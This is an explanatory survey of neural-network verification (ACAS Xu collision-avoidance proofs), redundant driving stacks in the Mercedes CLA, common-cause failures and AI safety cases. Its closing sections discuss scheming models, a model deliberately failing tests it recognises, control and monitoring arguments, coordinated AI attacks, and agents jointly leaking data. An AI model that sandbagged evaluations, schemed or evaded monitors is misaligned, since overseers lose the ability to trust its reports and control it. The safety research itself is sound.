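On the real networks, Reluplex split on a neuron only after five repairs had failed to settle it. It also kept narrowing the range of values each neuron could take, and splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often determined all the others.

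### Which properties hold

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | all 45 | proved for 41, unresolved for 4 |
| 2. In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" for an intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | proved for all |
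| 4. No "clear of conflict" for a slower intruder ahead and flying away | 42 | proved for all |
| 5. Strong right for a near intruder approaching from the left | N(1,1) | proved |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" for a sufficiently distant intruder | N(1,1) | proved |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | N(1,9) | unresolved |
| 8. "Clear of conflict" or weak left when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left | N(2,9) | false |
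| 9. Strong left for a nearby intruder, even after a weak right | N(3,3) | proved |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" for a distant intruder | N(4,5) | proved |

In total, Katz and colleagues proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, found counterexamples to 36, and ran out of time on 5. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which they planned to fix by retraining. They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. They may well be right, but then the property was wrong in those cases rather than the networks, and the usefulness of a proof depends on choosing the right property.

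Another weakness of the proofs is that Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates. Katz and colleagues kept the error small, but they say their safeguards don't guarantee a correct answer.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but in flight the controller decides again every second as the ownship turns and the situation changes. Closed-loop verification covers this repeated cycle, including the motion of the aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the cycle never leads to a near mid-air collision, which they define as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation.

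The setup makes the controller's task as easy as possible. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the system's range. A real system would face much worse conditions, so the controller should at least be safe in these.

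Bak and Tran used state quantisation, which means rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. With finitely many rounded states, they could run the networks on each relevant state and didn't need a solver to reason about neurons. They searched backwards:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small patches. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 patches.
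2. For each patch, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory that the ownship was following.
3. Run every network that could have been in use at that moment, and keep the states in which it would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from those states until none are left or the aircraft are out of range of each other.

If no states are left for any patch, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets back to the starting distance, it has found a path to a collision, and the researchers replay the encounter without rounding. If the collision disappears, they repeat the search with finer rounding.

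The search usually took less than a minute to find near mid-air collisions that also happened without rounding.

### One encounter, step by step

In the most worrying case, the aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second. Each step in the table is one second.

| Step | Previous advisory | Network | New advisory | Distance (feet) |
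|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | clear of conflict | N(1,1) | clear of conflict | 60,473 |
| 8 | clear of conflict | N(1,1) | weak right | 54,540 |
| 9 | weak right | N(3,1) | weak right | 53,551 |
| 55 | weak right | N(3,1) | strong right | 7,604 |
| 56 | strong right | N(5,1) | strong right | 6,566 |
| 59 | strong right | N(5,1) | weak right | 3,418 |
| 61 | weak right | N(3,1) | strong right | 1,299 |
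| 62 | strong right | N(5,1) | strong right | 254 |

Based on the positions at step 8, if the ownship had not turned, the intruder would have crossed behind it and passed about 4,250 feet to its right. Instead, the ownship turned right by almost 90 degrees over 54 seconds, into the intruder's path.

This is hard to attribute to any one network. A gentle turn at a distance of ten miles isn't dangerous, and the controller still had most of a minute to correct it. But the first weak right made N(3,1) the active network. N(3,1) kept repeating the advisory, and each repetition moved the ownship closer to the intruder's path. The networks share no weights, but they affect each other through the position of the aircraft and the record of the last advisory.

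### Why the proofs didn't rule this out

None of the ten properties covers any state in this encounter. Most require a much faster ownship, and the others require a slower intruder, a different heading or a different network. So the collision doesn't contradict any of Katz and colleagues' proofs.

The regions are also very small. The region for property 3 is about one part in 40 million of the full input space. A small region can still contain the most dangerous situations, but satisfying property 3 doesn't prevent a collision there. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. If they are at the same altitude, a strong turn would move the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. To avoid a near mid-air collision, the ownship would have to turn much earlier, in states that the property doesn't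 cover.

More properties would help, but it isn't clear how to tell when there are enough. Clavière and colleagues point out that aviation engineers normally derive a complete specification for each component from the requirements for the whole system. A neural network usually has only example inputs and outputs instead. The researchers therefore propose analysing the whole system without first breaking the safety requirement down into requirements for each network.

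### What closed-loop methods can prove

Given Bak and Tran's counterexamples, nobody can prove the original 45 networks safe over their full range of speeds, so a proof has to cover a narrower range or a modified system. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, but a manufacturer could add the rounding step to the real controller.

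This proof has two other limits. Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second, and aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in less than half a second. They also seem to have used a wrong value of τ. They list 50 seconds where Katz and colleagues, who include two of the networks' designers, list 40. One of Bak and Tran's recorded encounters also switches networks at the times 50 would imply. The error would affect encounters in which the aircraft start at different altitudes, including a counterexample with an ownship speed of 964 feet per second that ended with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, just below the 500-foot limit. It wouldn't affect the encounter traced above, in which τ is always 0.

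Even a failed proof attempt can find collisions that simulation misses. In random encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 near mid-air collisions per 1.5 million simulations. Across 150 million simulations, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

Other closed-loop proofs make different compromises. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied HorizontalCAS, a simpler system with fewer and smaller networks, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. According to Bak and Tran, the method used for HorizontalCAS can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, but the analysis fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and still took 227 hours of processor time. Clavière and colleagues' method covers every instant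 instead of one per second. They set it up for aircraft at the same altitude that start 8,000 feet apart at 700 and 600 feet per second. Because the method overestimates where the aircraft could go, it can prove safety, but a failed proof doesn't show that a collision is possible.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Checking single decisions has become much more routine. *Reluplex* reports that checking property 6 alone took about 50 hours. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a test that uses 186 combinations of the same ten properties and 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The 2026 competition kept this test, which still concerns one decision by one network.

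In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report two changes that affect what a proof covers. The competition has a new format for writing properties, which can refer to several networks or to several runs of one network. The old format couldn't do this. In principle, the new one could be used to state a property of two consecutive advisories. The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. The old rules allowed a small numerical tolerance, so if one tool proved a property and another found a counterexample to it, both answers could count as correct.

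*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates a property. This could be more informative for properties that fail only rarely, but it again covers one network at a time. The paper's version of property 2 forbids "clear of conflict" as the best option, whereas Katz and colleagues required only that it never be the worst, so the two papers' results for that property aren't comparable.

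*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) treats the original lookup table as the complete specification that a network normally lacks. It compares networks for simplified horizontal and vertical systems with the table at every point on its grid. The best networks matched at least 97% of the entries, and a small extra table supplies the right answer for the rest. Together, the network and the extra table are almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for the horizontal system and more than 10 times smaller for the vertical one.

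This guarantees agreement with the table at the grid points, but real aircraft are usually between them. The horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and the full ACAS X tables cover up to 10,000 times as many situations. Most importantly, if the table advises a turn into an intruder's path, the combined system will too, so the table itself still needs a closed-loop check for collisions.

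## Two driving systems running in parallel in one car

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a small family car, runs two driving systems at once, whereas only one of the ACAS Xu networks runs at any moment. A neural network turns camera images into a planned path, while conventional driving software checks that path and can supply a different one. The chip company NVIDIA developed both as part of a product called DRIVE AV. The designers added this redundancy deliberately, unlike the backup heads in a language model, which are a by-product of training. They hoped that whatever makes one system fail won't make the other fail.

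Mercedes sells the system as MB.Drive Assist Pro, which is Level 2 driver assistance on the standard 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, so drivers may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S* (Rivers, 2026) reports that customers in California will get it late in 2026. According to *Mercedes bringt neuen Fahrassistenten in die USA* (2026), Mercedes developed the Chinese version with a different company, Momenta, so NVIDIA's design applies to the American and European cars.

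### What each system does

NVIDIA assigns the core driving to the neural network, which Xinzhou Wu, its head of automotive, describes in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) as "pixel-in, trajectory-out". Engineers call such a model end-to-end because a single network does the whole job.

The conventional software, which NVIDIA calls the classical stack, divides driving among components. NVIDIA (2025) lists perception, which finds other road users; prediction, which estimates where they will go; and planning, which chooses a path.

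This division makes the classical stack easier to certify. An engineer can require the perception component to find a pedestrian 40 metres away in daylight, test that requirement, and trace a failure back to it. An end-to-end model need not have any internal value that represents a pedestrian, so it is not obvious which part of the model the requirement would apply to. Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's head of autonomous vehicle research, acknowledges in the company's announcement of its safety system that end-to-end designs rule out the traditional way of verifying a system from its components. Chief executive Jensen Huang says more bluntly of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models, that "we don't know what it can't do" in TechYes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview*.

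Checking a path is also simpler than choosing one. Suppose a safety check requires the car to be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. If v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 20 metres to stop. This rule is only an illustration, but an engineer could verify it for every speed without knowing how the model picked its path. The weak point is perception, because if the classical stack doesn't detect an obstacle, a path straight through it will pass the same check.

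### Choosing between the two plans

Public accounts differ on how the arbiter, the part that decides which plan controls the car, works. Wu says the classical stack acts as a guardrail, checking every path from the model at every frame. Stellar Moments' *Jensen Huang's CES 2026 Keynote* (2026), a third-party summary, describes an evaluator that gives control to the model when confidence is high and to the classical stack when it is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports, based on a demonstration video, that the car takes the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the model's.

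These could all be partial descriptions of one mechanism. NVIDIA's 2025 diagram shows either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan reaching the controls, which fits Wu's account best, but it also includes a signal for anomalies and uncertainty. The difference matters when one system misses something. Suppose a cyclist is ahead and the model is confident in its plan:

| Which system detects the cyclist | Classical stack can veto the model's plan | Confident model keeps control |
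|---|---|---|
| both | safe | safe |
| model only | safe, if the model's plan stands | safe |
| classical stack only | safe | collision |
| neither | collision | collision |

With a veto, the car hits a cyclist only if both systems miss the cyclist. If confidence alone decides, a confident mistake by the model is enough to cause the collision, even when the other system has detected the cyclist.

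A veto can also cause harm, because braking hard for no reason is dangerous in traffic. Suppose the model's plan is unsafe once in 10,000 cases and the arbiter catches 95% of those, which leaves 5 dangerous cases per million. If the arbiter also wrongly rejects one safe plan in 1,000, and one in 100 of those interventions creates a danger, false alarms add about 10 dangerous cases per million, twice as many as the misses. A stricter check could therefore make the car less safe overall.

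Timing is another difficulty. Wu says a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to produce a plan, while the model takes less than 100. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the arbiter has to allow for the two plans being based on slightly different moments. The fallback plan must also be drivable from wherever the car is when the switch happens. A series of switches can go wrong even if each looks sensible alone, the problem that closed-loop verification addressed for ACAS Xu.

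Every command passes through the arbiter, so the arbiter can undo the benefit of having two systems. If it sends an unsafe command once in a million cases, the car's failure rate can't be lower than that, however independent the two systems are.

### What the Euro NCAP award tested

Most public information about the two stacks comes from NVIDIA. The best-known independent evidence is an award from Euro NCAP, Europe's main car safety testing programme, which named the CLA its best performer of 2025. NVIDIA says DRIVE AV contributed to the result and describes the design as predictable, verifiable and resilient.

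Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz CLA* (2025) gives the car 94% for protecting adult occupants, 89% for children, 93% for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and 85% for safety assistance. Much of the assessment concerns crash protection, including the airbags, the seats and a bonnet that lifts to cushion a pedestrian. The tests of active systems covered automatic emergency braking, lane keeping, speed assistance and driver monitoring. The CLA did well in nearly all of them, scoring 8.7 out of 9 points for braking for pedestrians and 8 out of 8 for cyclists.

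That is good evidence that the emergency braking works in those scenarios, and NVIDIA's software may well have contributed. But the award didn't cover driving from one address to another. Euro NCAP (2026) calculated it from a weighted sum of the four scores and considered only standard equipment, whereas MB.Drive Assist Pro costs American customers $3,950 for three years. The published tests also didn't measure how either stack performed with the other switched off, or how often both were wrong at once, so two stacks that always failed together could have earned the same score.

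La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* gives an independent account of an October 2026 test drive past lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks. The driver never had to take over, though in one right turn the car was a bit too assertive and a cyclist had to swerve around it. The drive is encouraging for an assistance system, but one drive can't reveal rare failures, and a passenger can't tell from the car's behaviour which stack produced a given path.

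### Failing together

Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

of cases, or once in 100 million. Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a dazzled camera. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With p as the failure rate of each system and β as the share with a common cause, the pair fails together at a rate of about

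βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.000005 + 0.000000009

This is about once in 200,000 cases, or 500 times as often as if the two systems failed independently. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the common cause. If β stayed at 5%, making each system ten times more reliable would make joint failures only ten times rarer, instead of the hundred times expected if failures were independent. β would have to be about 0.01% for the common cause to contribute no more than independent failures do.

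Inspecting each system separately can't supply that number. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in N, a tester needs about 3N representative cases without a failure. That means 30,000 cases for each system alone, which is manageable, but 300 million for the pair. Wu says NVIDIA runs about five million simulated tests a day, so the pair's test would take 60 days even if the software never changed and the simulations matched real roads. A smaller joint test is still worthwhile, because if 5% of failures had a common cause, running both systems on 600,000 cases would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one joint failure.

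Several things could plausibly cause both of the CLA's driving stacks to fail together. *Mercedes bringt neuen Fahrassistenten in die USA* reports that about 30 sensors, including ten cameras and five radars, feed one computer. RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single NVIDIA Orin chip, although NVIDIA says the car's architecture includes hardware redundancy. Wu says that both stacks use some information from navigation maps, so a map error could cause errors in both.

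### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Two systems can also fail together even when they share no equipment. In the 1970s, software engineers began to promote N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. They hoped that different people would make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

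Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was wrong on only about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later looked for the faults responsible. Some programmers had made the same logical error. Others had made different errors that happened to cause failures on the same difficult inputs, so programs could fail together without sharing an idea or a line of code.

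Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the students' development process was too loose, and that more disciplined specification and testing would have removed the faults. This is a fair reason to question how far the numbers generalise. It is a weaker defence of the claim that versions fail independently, because a better process could reduce the failures without making the remaining ones unrelated.

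A better defence of diverse design is that it can help a great deal even when programs don't fail independently. By Knight and Leveson's counts, the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million. A majority vote among three programs picked at random would have failed on about 37, assuming that any two wrong programs outvote the third. The vote would have been 19 times more reliable than one program, though with independent failures it would have failed on only about one input per million. Les Hatton argued from the same data in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that developers didn't know how to make a single program that much more reliable. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption of independence, but they hadn't claimed that diversity was useless.

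Eckhardt and Lee had already explained mathematically why independence fails, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. If p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of driving situations are hard for both systems, and each system independently fails in 1% of those and never otherwise. Each fails once in 10,000 situations overall, but they fail together once in a million, which is 100 times the p² estimate, solely because the same situations are hard for both.

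*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends this to systems built by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If situations that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two systems fail together less often than independence predicts. This is probably the strongest argument for the CLA's design, since a learned model and a component-based planner differ much more than two students' programs do. NVIDIA makes a similar case in an interview with S&P Global, describing the two stacks as diverse algorithms. But fog makes the road harder to read by either method, and only measurements of joint failures could show whether such shared difficulties outweigh the benefit of using different methods.

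### Errors that AI models share

A designer might replace the classical stack with a second neural network from another developer. Research on language models suggests that the two networks would still tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both their companies and their architectures differed.

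*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which is a problem when one model is used to check another.

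None of these figures can be used as β for a car. The 60% is how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, and exam questions are very different from traffic. But the findings matter if the classical stack also uses neural networks for perception. If those networks were trained on the same recordings as the end-to-end model, the two stacks could miss the same unusual objects despite their different designs.

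### What ISO 26262 requires of redundant parts

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, a developer can't simply assume independence. The standard grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity levels), with D the strictest. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. QM, the level below A, requires only ordinary quality management.

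A developer may divide a requirement between redundant parts and give each part a lower grade. An ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. The standard attaches conditions:

- Each part must be able to satisfy the original safety requirement by itself.
- The developer must analyse dependent failures, which include common causes and cascades, where a fault in one part makes the other fail. For every plausible one, the developer has to show that it can't happen or that the design controls it.
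- Integration tests must still meet the original grade, and so must the targets for random hardware faults.

The standard also warns that two copies of the same component generally aren't independent enough, because they share the same design faults. When one part performs the function and the other protects against its failures, the protective part should get the higher grade.

In a car like the CLA, assigning D to the classical stack and QM to the neural model would avoid having to verify the model to the strictest level. The classical stack would then have to meet the whole safety requirement on its own, including detecting every relevant hazard. It could drive less smoothly than the model, but its perception would still have to be good enough to meet the requirement.

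NVIDIA reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD certified its development process and its DriveOS 6.0 operating system to ASIL D, and that another testing company, TÜV Rheinland, assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. The DriveOS certificate is relevant to a common cause of failure, since a crash of a shared operating system could stop both stacks, but it doesn't show that their perception fails independently. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* now describes its driving model as paired with "independent safety checks", but gives no joint failure rate to support the claim of independence.

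Wu says Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within set limits, need redundant computers and sensors as well as redundant software. In a Level 2 car, the driver has to handle whatever the shared hardware can't. Drivers are an imperfect backup, and Rivers warns that systems like this can give them a false sense of security. Euro NCAP gave the CLA's driver monitoring one point out of two.

ISO 26262 also deals mainly with malfunctions, but a camera dazzled by low sun or a model that misreads a strange scene may be working exactly as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A developer who analysed every shared chip, cable and power supply under ISO 26262 could therefore still miss a street scene that neither stack can handle.

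## Building a safety case from component claims

A car maker that buys an operating system certified to ASIL D still has to argue that its car is safe. The certificate covers only one part, and a safety case is the argument that connects it to what the car does on the road. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and researchers are now adapting them to AI.

### What a safety case contains

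Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case for the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough. Their template has five kinds of parts:

- A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the model is bad at finding security flaws".
- An argument links a claim to more specific claims below it. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one for each way an attacker might use the model. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to test, such as "the model failed this set of hacking exercises".
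- Evidence supports the most specific claims directly. It can be a test result, a mathematical proof or an expert's opinion.
- An assumption is something that must be true for an argument to work. The substitution above assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues write assumptions as "side-claims", which need support of their own.
- A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. For instance, the model might recognise the exercises as a test and do badly on purpose.

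The assumptions are often the hardest part to support. A developer can easily document that a model failed an exercise, but it is much harder to show that the exercises cover what a determined attacker would try.

A modular safety case assigns claims to components, so that each component's developer can supply the evidence for its claims. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose doing this in two stages. The developer first divides everything it plans to deploy into small subsystems, such as a language model and a second model that monitors its outputs, and argues that no subsystem is likely to cause a catastrophe by itself. It then argues separately about what the subsystems could do together.

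Even the first stage involves more than checking each subsystem. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a subsystem, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Clymer and colleagues consider this formula too simple, because a developer that catches one attempt will respond. If the developer shuts everything down after the first attempt it catches, the risk is the chance that an attempt succeeds before then. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught, that risk is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, once attempts begin. This calculation still treats attempts as independent, although a system that fails unnoticed might learn from the failure.

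The second stage covers dangers that require several subsystems. Many AI systems might attack at once, before the developer can react, or pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none could design alone. One harmful prompt might spread from system to system like a computer virus. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of dangerous research changes as the number of cooperating systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They acknowledge that their methods are much easier to apply to one subsystem than to a thousand.

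### Reusable arguments and component safety cases

Two proposals from 2026 would let people reuse parts of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a library of templates and smaller "patterns", which are pieces of argument for recurring problems. One pattern is for systems that can't be tested against agreed right answers. People can argue that such a system is safe enough by comparing its risks with those of whatever it replaces.

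Several reasons have been given for a shared library of safety arguments. Organisations use terms inconsistently, so two "robustness claims" may mean different things, and most published examples deal with isolated problems. A supplier may also update its model without notice, so a company that builds on that model may no longer be running the version it assessed. A common structure would make it easier to see which claims need checking again. The risk is that people will copy an argument without checking whether its assumptions hold for their own system.

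The second proposal is that AI developers should supply safety cases for their models as components. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reached this view in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* by trying to write a safety case for an imaginary customer, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people, and it wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

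They began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals of its own. RobotCorp couldn't rely on it, for three reasons:

- It covered use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp wouldn't get with the model.
- It ruled out only "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.
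- It had defeaters that nobody had resolved, including some that DeepMind's own researchers had identified.

One member of Barrett's team had also led the outside review of DeepMind's case, so the third reason isn't an independent judgement. The first reason doesn't depend on that review, and it matters most for modular safety cases. DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument, a claim that a model can't cause the harm even without safeguards. Barrett and colleagues reply that it was really a control argument, a claim that the model can't cause the harm when particular safeguards are in place. That claim depends partly on the safeguards, so a customer who lacks them can't reuse it.

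RobotCorp's imaginary safety team narrowed the plan to a coding agent for product developers and added its own controls. The team still couldn't justify deployment, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether the company should invest in more controls and evidence.

Barrett and colleagues want a component case to state the conditions under which its claims hold and what the customer must do to meet them. It should also describe known failures and routes of attack, and give test results for an identified version of the model. The results should be detailed enough for customers to judge how capable an AI their controls must withstand. Suppliers in other industries already do much of this. Under ISO 26262, for example, a company can develop a part without a particular car in mind if it lists its assumptions about how car makers will use the part.

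They expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. A developer could instead argue that its model is safe in any setting because it is aligned, but they know of no component case that makes this argument. For now, most useful component claims will probably be conditional.

### Promises with conditions

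Assume-guarantee reasoning combines conditional claims. Each claim is that a component has a property under stated conditions, and someone must show that the other components, or the people running the system, meet those conditions. Cliff Jones published an early version in 1983 for programs that interfere with one another.

Suppose a company uses one AI system to write software and another to review it, with these invented figures:

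| Component | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | at most 1 change in 1,000 has a dangerous fault, and no change exceeds 200 lines | all tasks come from an approved list |
| Reviewer | catches at least 99% of dangerous faults | no change exceeds 200 lines |

The writer's promise about length meets the reviewer's condition. Nothing in the table meets the writer's condition, so the company has to control the tasks itself. If it does, the share of changes with a dangerous fault that the reviewer misses is at most

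1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This works only if the 99% figure applies to the faults this writer makes. If the reviewer's developer measured it on mistakes by human programmers, or if both systems use the same underlying model, a common-cause failure could make the true figure much lower. The reviewer's condition should therefore specify the kinds of faults as well as the length of the changes.

Each proof about an ACAS Xu network held only for a stated region of inputs, and nobody had shown that the rest of the system would keep the aircraft safe when inputs fell outside that region.

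A trap appears when two components rely on each other. Suppose the writer tries to answer every review comment in its next change, so it can keep changes short only if the reviews are short. The promises might now be:

- Writer: if every review is at most 50 lines, every change is at most 200 lines.
- Reviewer: if every change is at most 200 lines, every review is at most 50 lines.

The two promises don't guarantee that changes or reviews will be short, even though each promise seems to meet the other's condition. Suppose every change has 5,000 lines and every review has 500. Both promises still hold, because neither condition is met. In logical terms, "if R then C" and "if C then R" are both true when R and C are both false.

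The company can avoid circular reasoning by ordering the promises in time. It checks directly that the first change is short. The reviewer promises that its next review will be short if all changes so far have been short, and the writer promises that its next change will be short if all reviews so far have been short. The first review must then be short, so the second change must be short, and so on for as long as the system runs.

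This method works for claims that something bad will never happen, because any violation would have to start with a first one, and the component claims rule that out. It doesn't generally work for claims that something good will eventually happen. If the claim about each component is that it will act once the other has acted, both can wait forever without making either claim false.

### When two safe agents are unsafe together

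Conditions matter because two components can each be safe alone and unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with just three capabilities. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a third, forbidden capability F requires both. For example, A might be reading a company's customer records, B sending email outside the company, and F leaking the records.

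Let cl(S) be everything that an agent or group can reach from a set of capabilities S by applying the available rules repeatedly. The only rule here is that A and B together give F, so

cl({A}) = {A}, cl({B}) = {B}, cl({A, B}) = {A, B, F}

Each agent passes a check for F, but the pair fails it. This couldn't happen if every rule needed only one capability, because the pair could then reach only what at least one of the agents could reach alone.

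Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and his paper notes that a provisional patent protects its methods, so he has a commercial interest in persuading people that they need such checks. He acknowledges that the mathematics is old and presents its application to AI agents as his contribution. Logic programming researchers had long known of the same effect, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions that are harmless separately.

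Spera examined 900 records of AI tool use from two public collections and found joint dependencies in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench). A joint dependency means that one step needs several others, as when software must know both the flights and the hotels before it can find the cheapest trip. The figure shows that the pattern in the theorem is common, but it doesn't measure how often agents combine to do something dangerous.

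The figure may also be too high for ordinary use, because Spera chose collections of tasks that involve several tools. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people who labeled a sample of the records mostly agreed with each other. One team processed both collections, and results from two more are pending.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Spera's theorem proves that two agents may be able to reach F together even if neither can reach it alone. This is narrower than his conclusion that separate checks can't guarantee the safety of the whole system "regardless of how carefully those components are designed". Other claims about components can support a conclusion about the whole system. For example, if evaluators show that every agent lacks B and that nothing the agents can do together would produce B, then by the rule above no group of them can reach F. These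 are still mostly claims about single agents, but the evaluators chose them with the dangerous combination in mind.

Assume-guarantee reasoning gives the same result. The first agent's developer could promise that the agent won't leak customer records as long as nothing connected to it can send email outside the company. Anyone adding the second agent would then know that it breaks this condition.

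Another theorem in Spera's paper shows how to combine guarantees more generally. It uses a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations of capabilities that reach a forbidden result but no longer do if any one is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets. In the example, the only such set apart from F itself is {A, B}, so a group with A and a harmless capability C is safe, but adding B makes it unsafe.

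Spera appears to be mistaken in saying that even deciding whether a given set belongs on this list is computationally hard (coNP-complete). His fast algorithm can compute what the set reaches, and an auditor can rerun it with each member removed in turn. For a set of 20 capabilities, that takes 21 quick runs. The real difficulty is that the list can be extremely long. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and there are two ways to get each, there are 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million.

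An auditor can check a small group without the full list by pooling the group's capabilities and running the algorithm once. But every version of the method needs a complete set of capabilities and rules. A company might be able to compile one for software tools with documented inputs and outputs. A large language model's abilities come in degrees, and nobody has a complete set for one, so the method could certify a model as safe only because the auditor left out a rule.

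### A worked argument about virology

GRAM is a good test of how much a component claim can support. A developer who wants to show that a language model served without its virology module gives no substantial help with virology could split this claim into five premises. The table rates how well the published GRAM results support each one.

| What the developer must show | Main evidence | Status |
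|---|---|---|
| The virology module holds the capability | switching it on restores nearly all of the model's skill at predicting virology papers | supported for predicting text |
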